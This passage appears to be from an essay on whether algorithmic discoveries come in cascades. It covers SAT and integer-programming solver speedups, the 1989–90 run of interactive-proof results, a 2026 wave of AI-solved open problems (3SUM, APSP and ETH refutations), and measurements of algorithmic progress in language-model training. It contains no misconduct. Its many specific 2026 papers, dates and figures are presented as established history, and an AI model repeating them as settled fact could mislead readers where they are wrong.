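Hardly any of this progress has made computers faster. Sherry and Thompson found no working implementation of Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 algorithm or its successors, because the savings appear only for matrices too large to use in practice. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that the first proof of the 9/4 bound also gave no competitive method for any particular size. Matrix multiplication is unusual in this respect. For the 65% of families where Sherry and Thompson could count the steps, the theoretical gains were nearly identical to the gains in steps.

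### Two kinds of practical solver

Solvers for logic problems and for planning problems have improved enormously in practice, for different reasons. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for a way to make a long list of logical conditions all true at once. Engineers use them to check chip designs, for example. Older solvers guessed the value of one variable after another and backed up whenever they hit a contradiction. With *conflict-driven clause learning*, the solver identifies which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a new condition that forbids that combination, so it can avoid the same mistake in the rest of the search.

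Grasp, a 1996 solver, introduced the method in roughly its modern form. João Marques-Silva, one of its creators, later timed solvers from different years on nine problems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per run. Five of the problems appear here, with the times Grace reports, in seconds.

| Problem | Posit (1994) | Grasp (1996) | Chaff (2003) | Minisat (2003) | Picosat (2008) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
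| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over limit | 35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over limit | over limit | 17 | 111 | 45 |
| w08_15 | over limit | over limit | over limit | 99 | 72 |
| c6288 | over limit | over limit | over limit | over limit | over limit |

On the first problem, Grasp was about 15,000 times faster than Posit. It's unclear whether Marques-Silva ran all the solvers on the same machine, but two years of better hardware could explain only a tiny part of the speedup. Chaff kept clause learning and made the routine work of applying the conditions much faster, and Minisat and Picosat continued this approach. Clause learning therefore looks like an insight that also started a cascade, since faster bookkeeping became far more valuable once solvers had so many learned conditions to track.

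The table exaggerates how sudden progress was. Marques-Silva chose a similar set of problems to illustrate rapid progress, and Grace gives more weight to competitions, whose organisers pick problems before anyone knows the results. In those competitions, times for industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. This progress was uneven, but the changes were far smaller than a factor of 15,000. The competition data also start after the largest jumps, so they can't show whether progress in the 1990s was equally smooth for most problems.

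Integer programming solvers look for the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on a route. Grace cites tests by Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. He compared versions of CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently on the same hardware, so faster chips should not have affected the result. Speed roughly doubled each year on average, a gain of tens of thousands of times over 16 years.

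The average hides at least one jump. Bixby has described a large one-time gain that came when solver developers implemented a backlog of ideas that mathematicians had published long before.

These gains arrived together because a team decided to implement the ideas together, a common cause that involves no new discovery. The same thing may have happened to a lesser degree with Gurobi. It gained more speed between its first and second versions than between its second and third, as one would expect of a new program whose developers already knew many techniques they had yet to add.

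A backlog also means that theory can advance while software shows little benefit from it. While the theory was accumulating, someone who measured only the speed of the software might have concluded that the mathematicians were making no progress. The publication dates of the same ideas are spread over many years, with no burst when the solvers became fast.

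## Problems solved in quick succession in 1989–1992 and 2026

Theoretical computer science has had at least two periods in which famous questions were solved within weeks of one another. In the winter of 1989–90, a small group of researchers worked out by e-mail how powerful a certain kind of proof is, and by 1992 their method had led to one of the field's central theorems. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved hundreds of open problems and refuted assumptions that computer scientists had built on for decades. The earlier discoveries seem to have each led to the next, whereas the arrival of AI models that were better at searching for solutions could by itself explain the 2026 burst.

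In a cascade, the problems should be closely related and their solutions should share methods, in an order that would be hard to reverse. A stronger searcher should solve unrelated problems at about the same time, soon after it improves. This test is not conclusive, because a very general method could solve problems in unrelated fields, and someone could apply a new searcher to only one field.

### Proof by conversation

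An ordinary proof is a text that a checker reads. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs short enough to check quickly. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing time questions a prover who has unlimited time but may lie. The checker chooses questions at random and accepts a tiny risk of error. László Babai proposed one of the two original versions in the mid-1980s, and *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) recounts what followed.

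Researchers knew that interactive proofs could not go beyond PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most expected them to fall far short of it. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed a hypothetical table such that, if every program could consult it, interactive proofs couldn't always show that a formula has no solution. Most known proof methods work equally well with or without such a table, so they seemed unlikely to show that interactive proofs could always do so without one. Babai calls this an "emotional barrier".

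The method that got past it turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "and" becomes multiplication. The formula "*x* or *y*" then becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 for three of the four possible assignments. A lying prover might claim that it equals 1 for all four.

1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4 and sends, say, 2*x* + 1.
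2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, perhaps 5. The prover's formula gives 11 where the true one gives 6, so the prover must now defend the 11.
3. The prover sends a formula in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The true formula is 5 − 4*y*.
4. The checker picks a random *y*, perhaps 7, and works out *x* + *y* − *xy* directly, which gives −23. The lie survives only if the prover's formula also gives −23.

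Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a thousand numbers, the prover has at most one chance in a thousand of escaping detection in each round. Longer formulas give curves instead of lines, but the same reasoning holds if the checker picks from more numbers. For a formula with a hundred variables, the checker needs about a hundred rounds, while counting the solutions directly could require trying 2^100 assignments.

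Babai's account dates each step to the day:

| Announced | Result | What it built on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 November 1989 | Noam Nisan: several provers, questioned separately, can prove the value of a permanent | A trick of Richard Lipton's for checking programs |
| 13 December | Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan: one prover is enough | Nisan's result |
| 26 December | Adi Shamir: interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE (IP = PSPACE) | The 13 December protocol |
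| 28 December | Jin-yi Cai: several provers can do the same in a single round | The same protocol, then Shamir's |
| 17 January 1990 | Babai, Fortnow and Lund: several provers reach NEXP (MIP = NEXP) | The same protocol, with a new test |

The permanent is a number calculated from a grid of numbers, like the determinant but without the minus signs. In the summer of 1989 Seinosuke Toda had shown that computing it is at least as hard as solving any problem in a whole hierarchy above NP, so a proof system for permanents also covered all of those problems.

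Shamir needed only a small step once the right tool existed. PSPACE problems are equivalent to formulas that alternate "for every" with "there is". In the arithmetic version, each "for every" multiplies two expressions and can double the polynomial's degree, so twenty could raise it a millionfold. Shamir renamed the variables so that none passes through more than two "for every" steps. This keeps the degree low, so the earlier protocol works almost unchanged.

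Babai, Fortnow and Lund studied NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. They treated the provers' answers as entries in an enormous table and devised a way to test, from a few samples along straight lines, whether the table is close to a simple polynomial. In 1991 researchers scaled this method down to proofs of ordinary size, and Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy used it to show that even approximating the size of the largest fully connected group in a network is hard. In 1992 Arora and Safra, followed by Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, proved the PCP theorem. It states that the proof of any NP statement can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof, will reject a false one at least half the time.

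This burst meets the test for a cascade about as well as any historical episode could. The results share one technique and concern one family of questions. Shamir's theorem implies the 13 December result, so in principle somebody could have proved Shamir's theorem first, but his proof runs the earlier protocol on a rewritten formula.

But search effort also increased. Babai estimated that a dozen people, perhaps more, raced to settle PSPACE after 13 December. They knew that whoever announced first by e-mail would end the contest. *the speed of communication* (2012), a post on Lipton's blog, credits the "frenzy" of messages with leading to the final form of the theorem. E-mail surely shortened the gaps between results, but researchers had it before November 1989 without any such burst. The first discoveries prompted the extra effort, and everyone who joined the race had the same new tool.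 Some of the speed-up may therefore be due to more people working on the problems rather than to easier problems.

### The hardness assumptions that fell in October 2026

For many problems, researchers have never found a method much faster than the obvious one. They use some of these problems to judge how hard others are. If a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for one of these problems, A, then B is probably hard too. The translation from A to B is called a *reduction*, and computer scientists have published hundreds of them.

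On 5 October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the main hypotheses used to gauge the difficulty of other problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. The paper reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the 3SUM saving would be about 1% even without the enormous constant factors that the notation hides, but the result mattered because the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents.

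Both results come from one algorithm for a simpler task. Given two large groups of people, a small third group, and a list of pairs with one person from each large group, the algorithm counts the people in the small group whom both members of each pair know. These counts are entries in a product of two matrices. The obvious methods are to calculate each count separately or to compute the whole product and discard most of it. The new algorithm starts the full multiplication but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to any of these counts. So many of the counts share branches that the total work is less than writing out the full product would take.

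An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. Claude found this algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Anthropic sent the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they simplified and extended it.

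Much of the rest followed from old reductions, which researchers had designed to show that the counting task must be hard if 3SUM and APSP are. The same reductions turned a fast method for the counting task into faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and dozens of other problems, from packing a knapsack to comparing RNA structures. In the terms used here, the algorithm is an insight whose range other people had worked out years earlier. A historian could fairly count its consequences as one discovery or as fifty separate ones.

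The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) fell three weeks later. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying everything takes 2^*n* attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that no method can avoid exponential growth in *n*, though it might reduce the rate. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation by an AI model. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take time

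2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of *n* until there were 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, who had helped to devise the 1989 protocol. By 29 October V. Tulsyan had written a note on how large a formula must be before the new algorithms run faster than brute force, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduced that size. On 10 November *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the speedup from 3-SAT to simulations of any computation that proceeds by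 guessing.

### Whether one result used another

Some of these links are clear. Strassle's theorem starts from the ETH algorithms. The 3SUM algorithm grew out of matrix-multiplication work by Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith from 1981 and 1982. OpenAI's new matrix-multiplication bound, published a day after the 3SUM paper, also relied on a theorem of Schönhage's, but neither result came from the other. Anthropic had shared the 3SUM algorithm in September, so OpenAI's later release can't have prompted it.

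The link between 3SUM and ETH is much less certain. Before ETH was refuted, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two of the people who best understood the 3SUM algorithm, did not see how it would help with satisfiability. They explained that nobody knew a reduction from satisfiability to their counting task, and that their technique did not appear to work on the related triangle problems to which satisfiability does reduce.

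The dates leave both explanations open. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives the same date for its model's core algorithm. The two companies could hardly have planned to finish on the same day. Their models may have reached similar strength, or the announcements of 5 and 6 October may have led both companies to try the same target. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) cites several papers on the limits of matrix-multiplication methods, a hint that the ETH proof also draws on that subject. But a bibliography is weak evidence of how a proof was found, especially when the author is a model that has read most of the literature.

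This history could be rerun, unlike the events of 1989. A company could give the same model the 3-SAT problem many times, with and without the 3SUM paper, and compare the success rates. This would be the same kind of experiment as removing a rewarded function from digital organisms.

The 3SUM result clearly led to one later paper. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 17 November 2026) gave a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. As a by-product, it sped up the search for k numbers that add up to zero, for any odd k of five or more. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to extend their own method beyond three numbers and failed.

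### Hundreds of problems at once

These complexity results were a small part of a much larger set of results. OpenAI's release of 6 October, which included the matrix-multiplication bound, had solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its internal model had tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes solutions in fields from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. The release contained 722 manuscripts and, according to Zvi, resolved 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list.

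In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

The earlier figures show at most 31 resolutions in 34 years, so the normal rate was less than one a year. At that rate, chance alone would give about a 40% probability of at least one year with four or more, so the old record needs no special explanation. The new figure is at least 70 times the old rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides an independent baseline similar to the old rate. It used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated that notable ones have a half-life of about 100 years, which implies about 0.7 resolutions a year among 100 open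 problems.

Papers mention a conjecture more often when other results depend on it, so the ranking probably favours hardness assumptions over equally deep questions that nobody has built on. Problems on the list may also be related, in which case one idea could solve several of them. The dates are when results were announced, so if a company holds back its results and publishes them together, the discoveries look more clustered than they were, though this can't explain much of a 70-fold increase over six months.

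Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Some people had suspected that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a machine can look for by trying huge numbers of cases.

### A stronger searcher with small cascades attached

By the test set out above, most of the 2026 burst seems to have come from a stronger searcher. The solved problems belong to unrelated fields, and the model worked on most of them from a single prompt, so one solution had little chance to help with another. On 26 October, OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH, a proof of a conjecture in analysis about how waves spread out, and a result on quantum field theories in four dimensions. It is hard to think of a discovery that would have made all three easier.

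The Unique Games Conjecture says that, for certain systems of equations, it is hard even to distinguish those that are almost fully solvable from those that are almost unsolvable. For two decades, researchers had expected to use it to derive the exact limits of approximation for many other problems. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. According to Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist whose messages Aaronson (2026) quotes in the *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* of his blog, the model also proved the main consequences directly, without using the conjecture. A strong enough searcher can evidently reach such results without the intermediate step that human experts had regarded as the natural route.

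The bursts also followed new models. In August an early version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems in areas as far apart as sphere packing, group theory and quantum games, using about $2,000 of computing in total. Zvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* adds that two models already available to the public could then solve at least one of the ten, the existence of "non-sofic" groups. So part of the burst happened because models had been able to solve some problems for a while before anyone asked them to.

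The search space was still uneven in 2026. About nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI tried stayed unsolved. Aaronson noted that the October release did not settle whether P equals NP, and was sure that OpenAI had tried. A list of the failures, which OpenAI has not published, would allow a better test of how much shared techniques contributed. If solved problems were much more likely than failed ones to be close to another solved problem, shared techniques might have contributed more than the range of subjects suggests.

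Some individual results led to a few others. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric question from 1946, and within a week human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) doesn't name the second conjecture. Together with the work that followed the 3SUM and ETH results, this shows that each success could make a few related problems easier to solve. But there were at most dozens of these follow-up results, compared with hundreds of separate successes by the model.

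### When a barrier falls

A discovery can also lead to others by changing what people think is worth trying. Researchers who accept a hardness assumption think that looking for a faster method is probably a waste of time. Once someone refutes the assumption, they may resume the search, even if the refutation provides no useful tools.

This happened on a small scale in 1989. Nisan's first result concerned several provers, but it overcame the same magic table that had seemed to rule out a single prover. Babai describes this as the subtler message of the November e-mail. It gave Fortnow and his colleagues a reason to look for the one-prover version, which they found two weeks later.

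The short 3SUM algorithm is probably the best example from 2026. It borrows Alman and Vassilevska Williams's idea of calculating only the wanted entries, but avoids their matrix methods. Its central subroutine had appeared in a 2010 paper on a different subject, and Jesper Nederlof had circulated an unpublished note with some similar ideas at a workshop in 2022. Most of the ingredients had been available for years, but researchers lacked a good reason to believe that they could be combined into an algorithm that nearly everyone thought impossible.

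People can easily exaggerate how far such beliefs hold a field back, since at least some experts had kept looking. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches like the successful one before 2026, using other matrix identities, and had failed. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher on satisfiability, told the news agency AFP in an interview, printed in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he was on record as a sceptic of ETH.

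The refutation of ETH may not lead many people to resume searching for dramatically faster methods either. Brunner and colleagues showed that most of the lower bounds derived from ETH hold almost unchanged under a weaker assumption from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Where ETH ruled out any method with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, the 1990 assumption still rules out an exponent of *n*^0.99.

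The 3SUM and APSP refutations removed more of the evidence that other problems are hard. Many problems are at least as hard as 3SUM without being equivalent to it, so the new algorithm does not speed them up, but the main evidence that they are hard is gone. One such problem is deciding whether any three of *n* points in the plane lie on a line. Alman and Vassilevska Williams know of no method for it that improves on *n*² steps at all. If researchers find faster methods for several such problems over the next year without drawing on the October algorithm, renewed effort will be a better explanation than a cascade, unless the solvers were simply using a stronger model.

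## The record of better methods for training language models

The AI models that solved many open problems in 2026 came out of another search, for better ways to train language models. Its record is messier than that of classical algorithms. Nobody can prove how many steps a network needs to learn English, so researchers have to train models and measure how good they are. They also bought far more chips while improving their methods, and because both changes make models better, their effects are hard to separate.

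The usual way to tell the two apart is to measure the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 1,000 hours on a chip to reach a certain score and a new one takes 250, the gain is 4. Performance usually means how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and the *loss* measures its errors.

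The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on model size, the amount of data and the date. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often attach this figure to 2012–2023, the span of the data. Ho and colleagues warned that no two models in their data showed a gain that large.

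This estimate provides little evidence about bursts because the formula assumes steady exponential progress. Ho and colleagues did test whether the pace differed before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference for 2017 and small differences for the other years, but judged the test too weak to rule out modest changes. Since they tested five years, the 2017 result alone is limited evidence that the pace changed.

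Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. Labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If labs with good methods use less data, the formula understates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent linking data to loss is about 0.37, but Ho's formula puts it at about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggested that the rate of progress might be overstated ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000-fold to about threefold. But the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and if the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula understates progress instead.

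### Taking a modern training recipe apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing inventions by experiment. They started with a small modern model of 3.6 million parameters (weights), swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components had only a small effect. The largest effect, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better rule for updating the parameters gave a 1.67-fold improvement, and a better way of marking word order gave 1.44-fold. A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output, gave 1.17-fold, and the schedule for the size of the updates made less than a 5% difference.

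At this small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for things they couldn't easily test, such as better data, which brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho's total was about 290 times as large.

They then asked whether some gains grow with the size of the training run. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes and fitted the results to

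loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the computation used, 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below, and *A* and *α* are constants for each kind of network. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as computation increases, and its advantage widens. It was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. On these curves, each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles it.

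An early-style Transformer, without four of the improvements made since 2017, had a scaling exponent of 0.089, very close to the modern Transformer's. So those improvements hardly changed how well Transformers scale.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Their rule gave too little to data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with the "Chinchilla" rule, under which model size and data should grow together. By Gundlach's formula, the gain is about 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations and about 7-fold at 10^23.

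Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them by number of doublings, which is a logarithmic scale. Two changes account for 88% of the total doublings. Most of "everything else" is a twofold gain from *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The estimate of that gain comes from other papers.

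The totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these curves had about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million, while even the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 124 million. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho pointed out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the curves must hold for another five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 operations. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930-fold.

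The shares have varied much less than the totals. The earlier version also attributed close to 90% of its total to changes whose value grows with scale, and those changes still accounted for most of it when Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents. But the shares depend on a fair comparison between the two networks, and the LSTM here was a plain one of a kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same computation. Part of the 352-fold gap may therefore exist because nearly everyone spent years improving Transformers while few people worked on LSTMs.

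Other estimates of the Transformer's gain are smaller. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 46), about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in their data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the original 2017 translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. All three groups treat the Transformer as a very large advance, but the record is much less lumpy on Ho's figures than on Gundlach's.

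### When growing budgets look like steady invention

Part of the disagreement arises because Ho's formula cannot represent a gain that grows with the budget. Byrnes (2026) gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 100 times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and that nobody invents anything in between. Someone who compares each year's models with an LSTM will record another tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year. This additional gain comes entirely from companies buying more chips, but it looks like a steady flow of new ideas.

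Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with growth rates. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their computing budgets, which grow every year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

A smooth curve is poor evidence that discoveries arrived smoothly. This weakens one of the more natural objections to the idea of bursts, but it isn't evidence that bursts happened. If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, most of the gain came from two advances, the Transformer in 2017 and the Chinchilla rule in 2022. That would make the record very uneven, but two dates five years apart can't show whether large advances tend to cluster.

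Gundlach and colleagues describe the record as long stretches of refinement broken by rare changes of architecture. That is a fair description of how uneven and sudden the inventions were, but the gains from even the largest, the Transformer, built up over years as budgets grew. By their curves, its gain was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets.

Growing budgets could also produce real clusters of discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale-dependent methods get easier to notice as training runs get larger, because even a clumsy version starts to beat a well-tuned rival. If budgets quickly passed the point at which several such methods become useful, researchers might find them all within a year or two. The Chinchilla rule may be one example of such a discovery. Byrnes suggests that researchers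 found it fairly soon after it began to matter, and that finding it earlier would have required many very expensive runs.

*Mixture of experts* brought its largest benefits long after it was proposed. Sanderson and colleagues trace the concept to 1991 and the language-model version to 2017, and they find that the largest benefits came only in much bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites later studies that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These two figures are hard to reconcile because the larger gain was found at the smaller scale, yet both studies found that the gain grows with scale. If they are right about this growth, Gundlach's figures understate how much of the progress depended on larger compute budgets.

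*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different reading of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. If budgets had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that suit small runs. If this reading is right, the record reflects where researchers looked as well as what the search space contains.

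Some improvements help less as models get larger. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten rules for updating a model's parameters. Many of the newer rules had been reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. The best group was 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. A count of published improvements would therefore include several that barely help large models.

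### Whether the improvements helped one another

If improvements were independent, their gains would multiply. In Gundlach's small models, the separate gains multiplied together would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the full set of changes gave only 7.9-fold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, which together gave a 1.33-fold gain instead of the expected 3.55-fold.

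Gundlach and colleagues measured the separate gains by removing parts from a finished recipe. When gains measured this way predict too large a total, it suggests that the parts work better together, not that each improvement left less for the next to do. Suppose that two changes do nothing alone but double efficiency together. Removing either one loses the whole doubling, so multiplying the two measured gains gives a fourfold gain when the true gain is twofold. If the two changes did the same job, removing either would make no difference, and the same calculation would give no gain at all. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

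This would be a mild threshold effect, but its size is doubtful. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, the four changes gave a factor of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

A better test of whether improvements replace one another is to add them to an old recipe, first separately and then together. Sanderson and colleagues did this with two small models based on GPT-2, which they trained for 50,000 steps each:

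| Added to the old recipe | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation (rescales internal signals) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of these three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
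| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The three improvements were almost independent. Sanderson and colleagues class them as improvements that work at any scale, and the last two, which are forms of attention that use less compute, as ones that need large models. As expected, these forms of attention were less harmful in the larger model. But the combined gain from the three improvements shrank from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold, even though they were supposed to work at any scale. With only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, it is hard to say where either trend leads.

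Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a different pair of ingredients, the recipe for building and training a model and the text it is trained on. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

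Their compute-equivalent gains suggest more overlap than that. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a gain of about 44-fold, but their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Either way, better data didn't make better recipes much more valuable.

None of these experiments measured whether one improvement made the next easier to find, which is what a cascade requires. Two methods can work well together even if their inventors never heard of each other, and a method can belong to a cascade even if it overlaps completely with the earlier one that inspired it.

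### Many small steps

Most of these sources describe many modest gains, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Byrnes guesses that other changes to the core learning method have contributed less than a tenfold improvement since 2018. Patel and Han's figure of 3.7-fold for recipes is consistent with this. Patel and Han add that much of the work on recipes went into keeping large runs from breaking down, and that small experiments can't show the value of that work.

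The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful record of such steps because the hardware and the goal stay the same. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten entries, over which training time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8. Each of the nine steps made training between 1.05 and 1.47 times as fast, and the largest accounts for about 22% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. The gains are spread far more evenly than in Gundlach's record, as one might expect when the model stays small and the architecture never changes completely.

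The list also contains a small cascade. One entry introduced Muon, a new rule for updating parameters. The next entry improved Muon, and a later one spread Muon's extra computation across the eight chips. Neither follow-up would have been useful without the first entry. Together the three steps made training about 1.6 times as fast.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. This pause and burst may be the pattern that the original argument predicts, on a very small scale, but the record doesn't show how many people were trying in the spring or in the summer. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, calls the contest a "model organism" for algorithmic progress but warns that it misses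 effects that depend on scale.

Public records also leave out methods that companies keep private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while developers differed by as much as 61-fold in the computation they needed for the same capability. If the best methods stay private for years, publication dates don't reliably show when anyone first found them.

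Ho's more recent best guess is that improvements in software of all kinds, including data and the training that follows pretraining, reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho found it hard to attribute such a large difference to algorithms because the two models look fairly similar, and thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both contributed.

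### From attention to reasoning models

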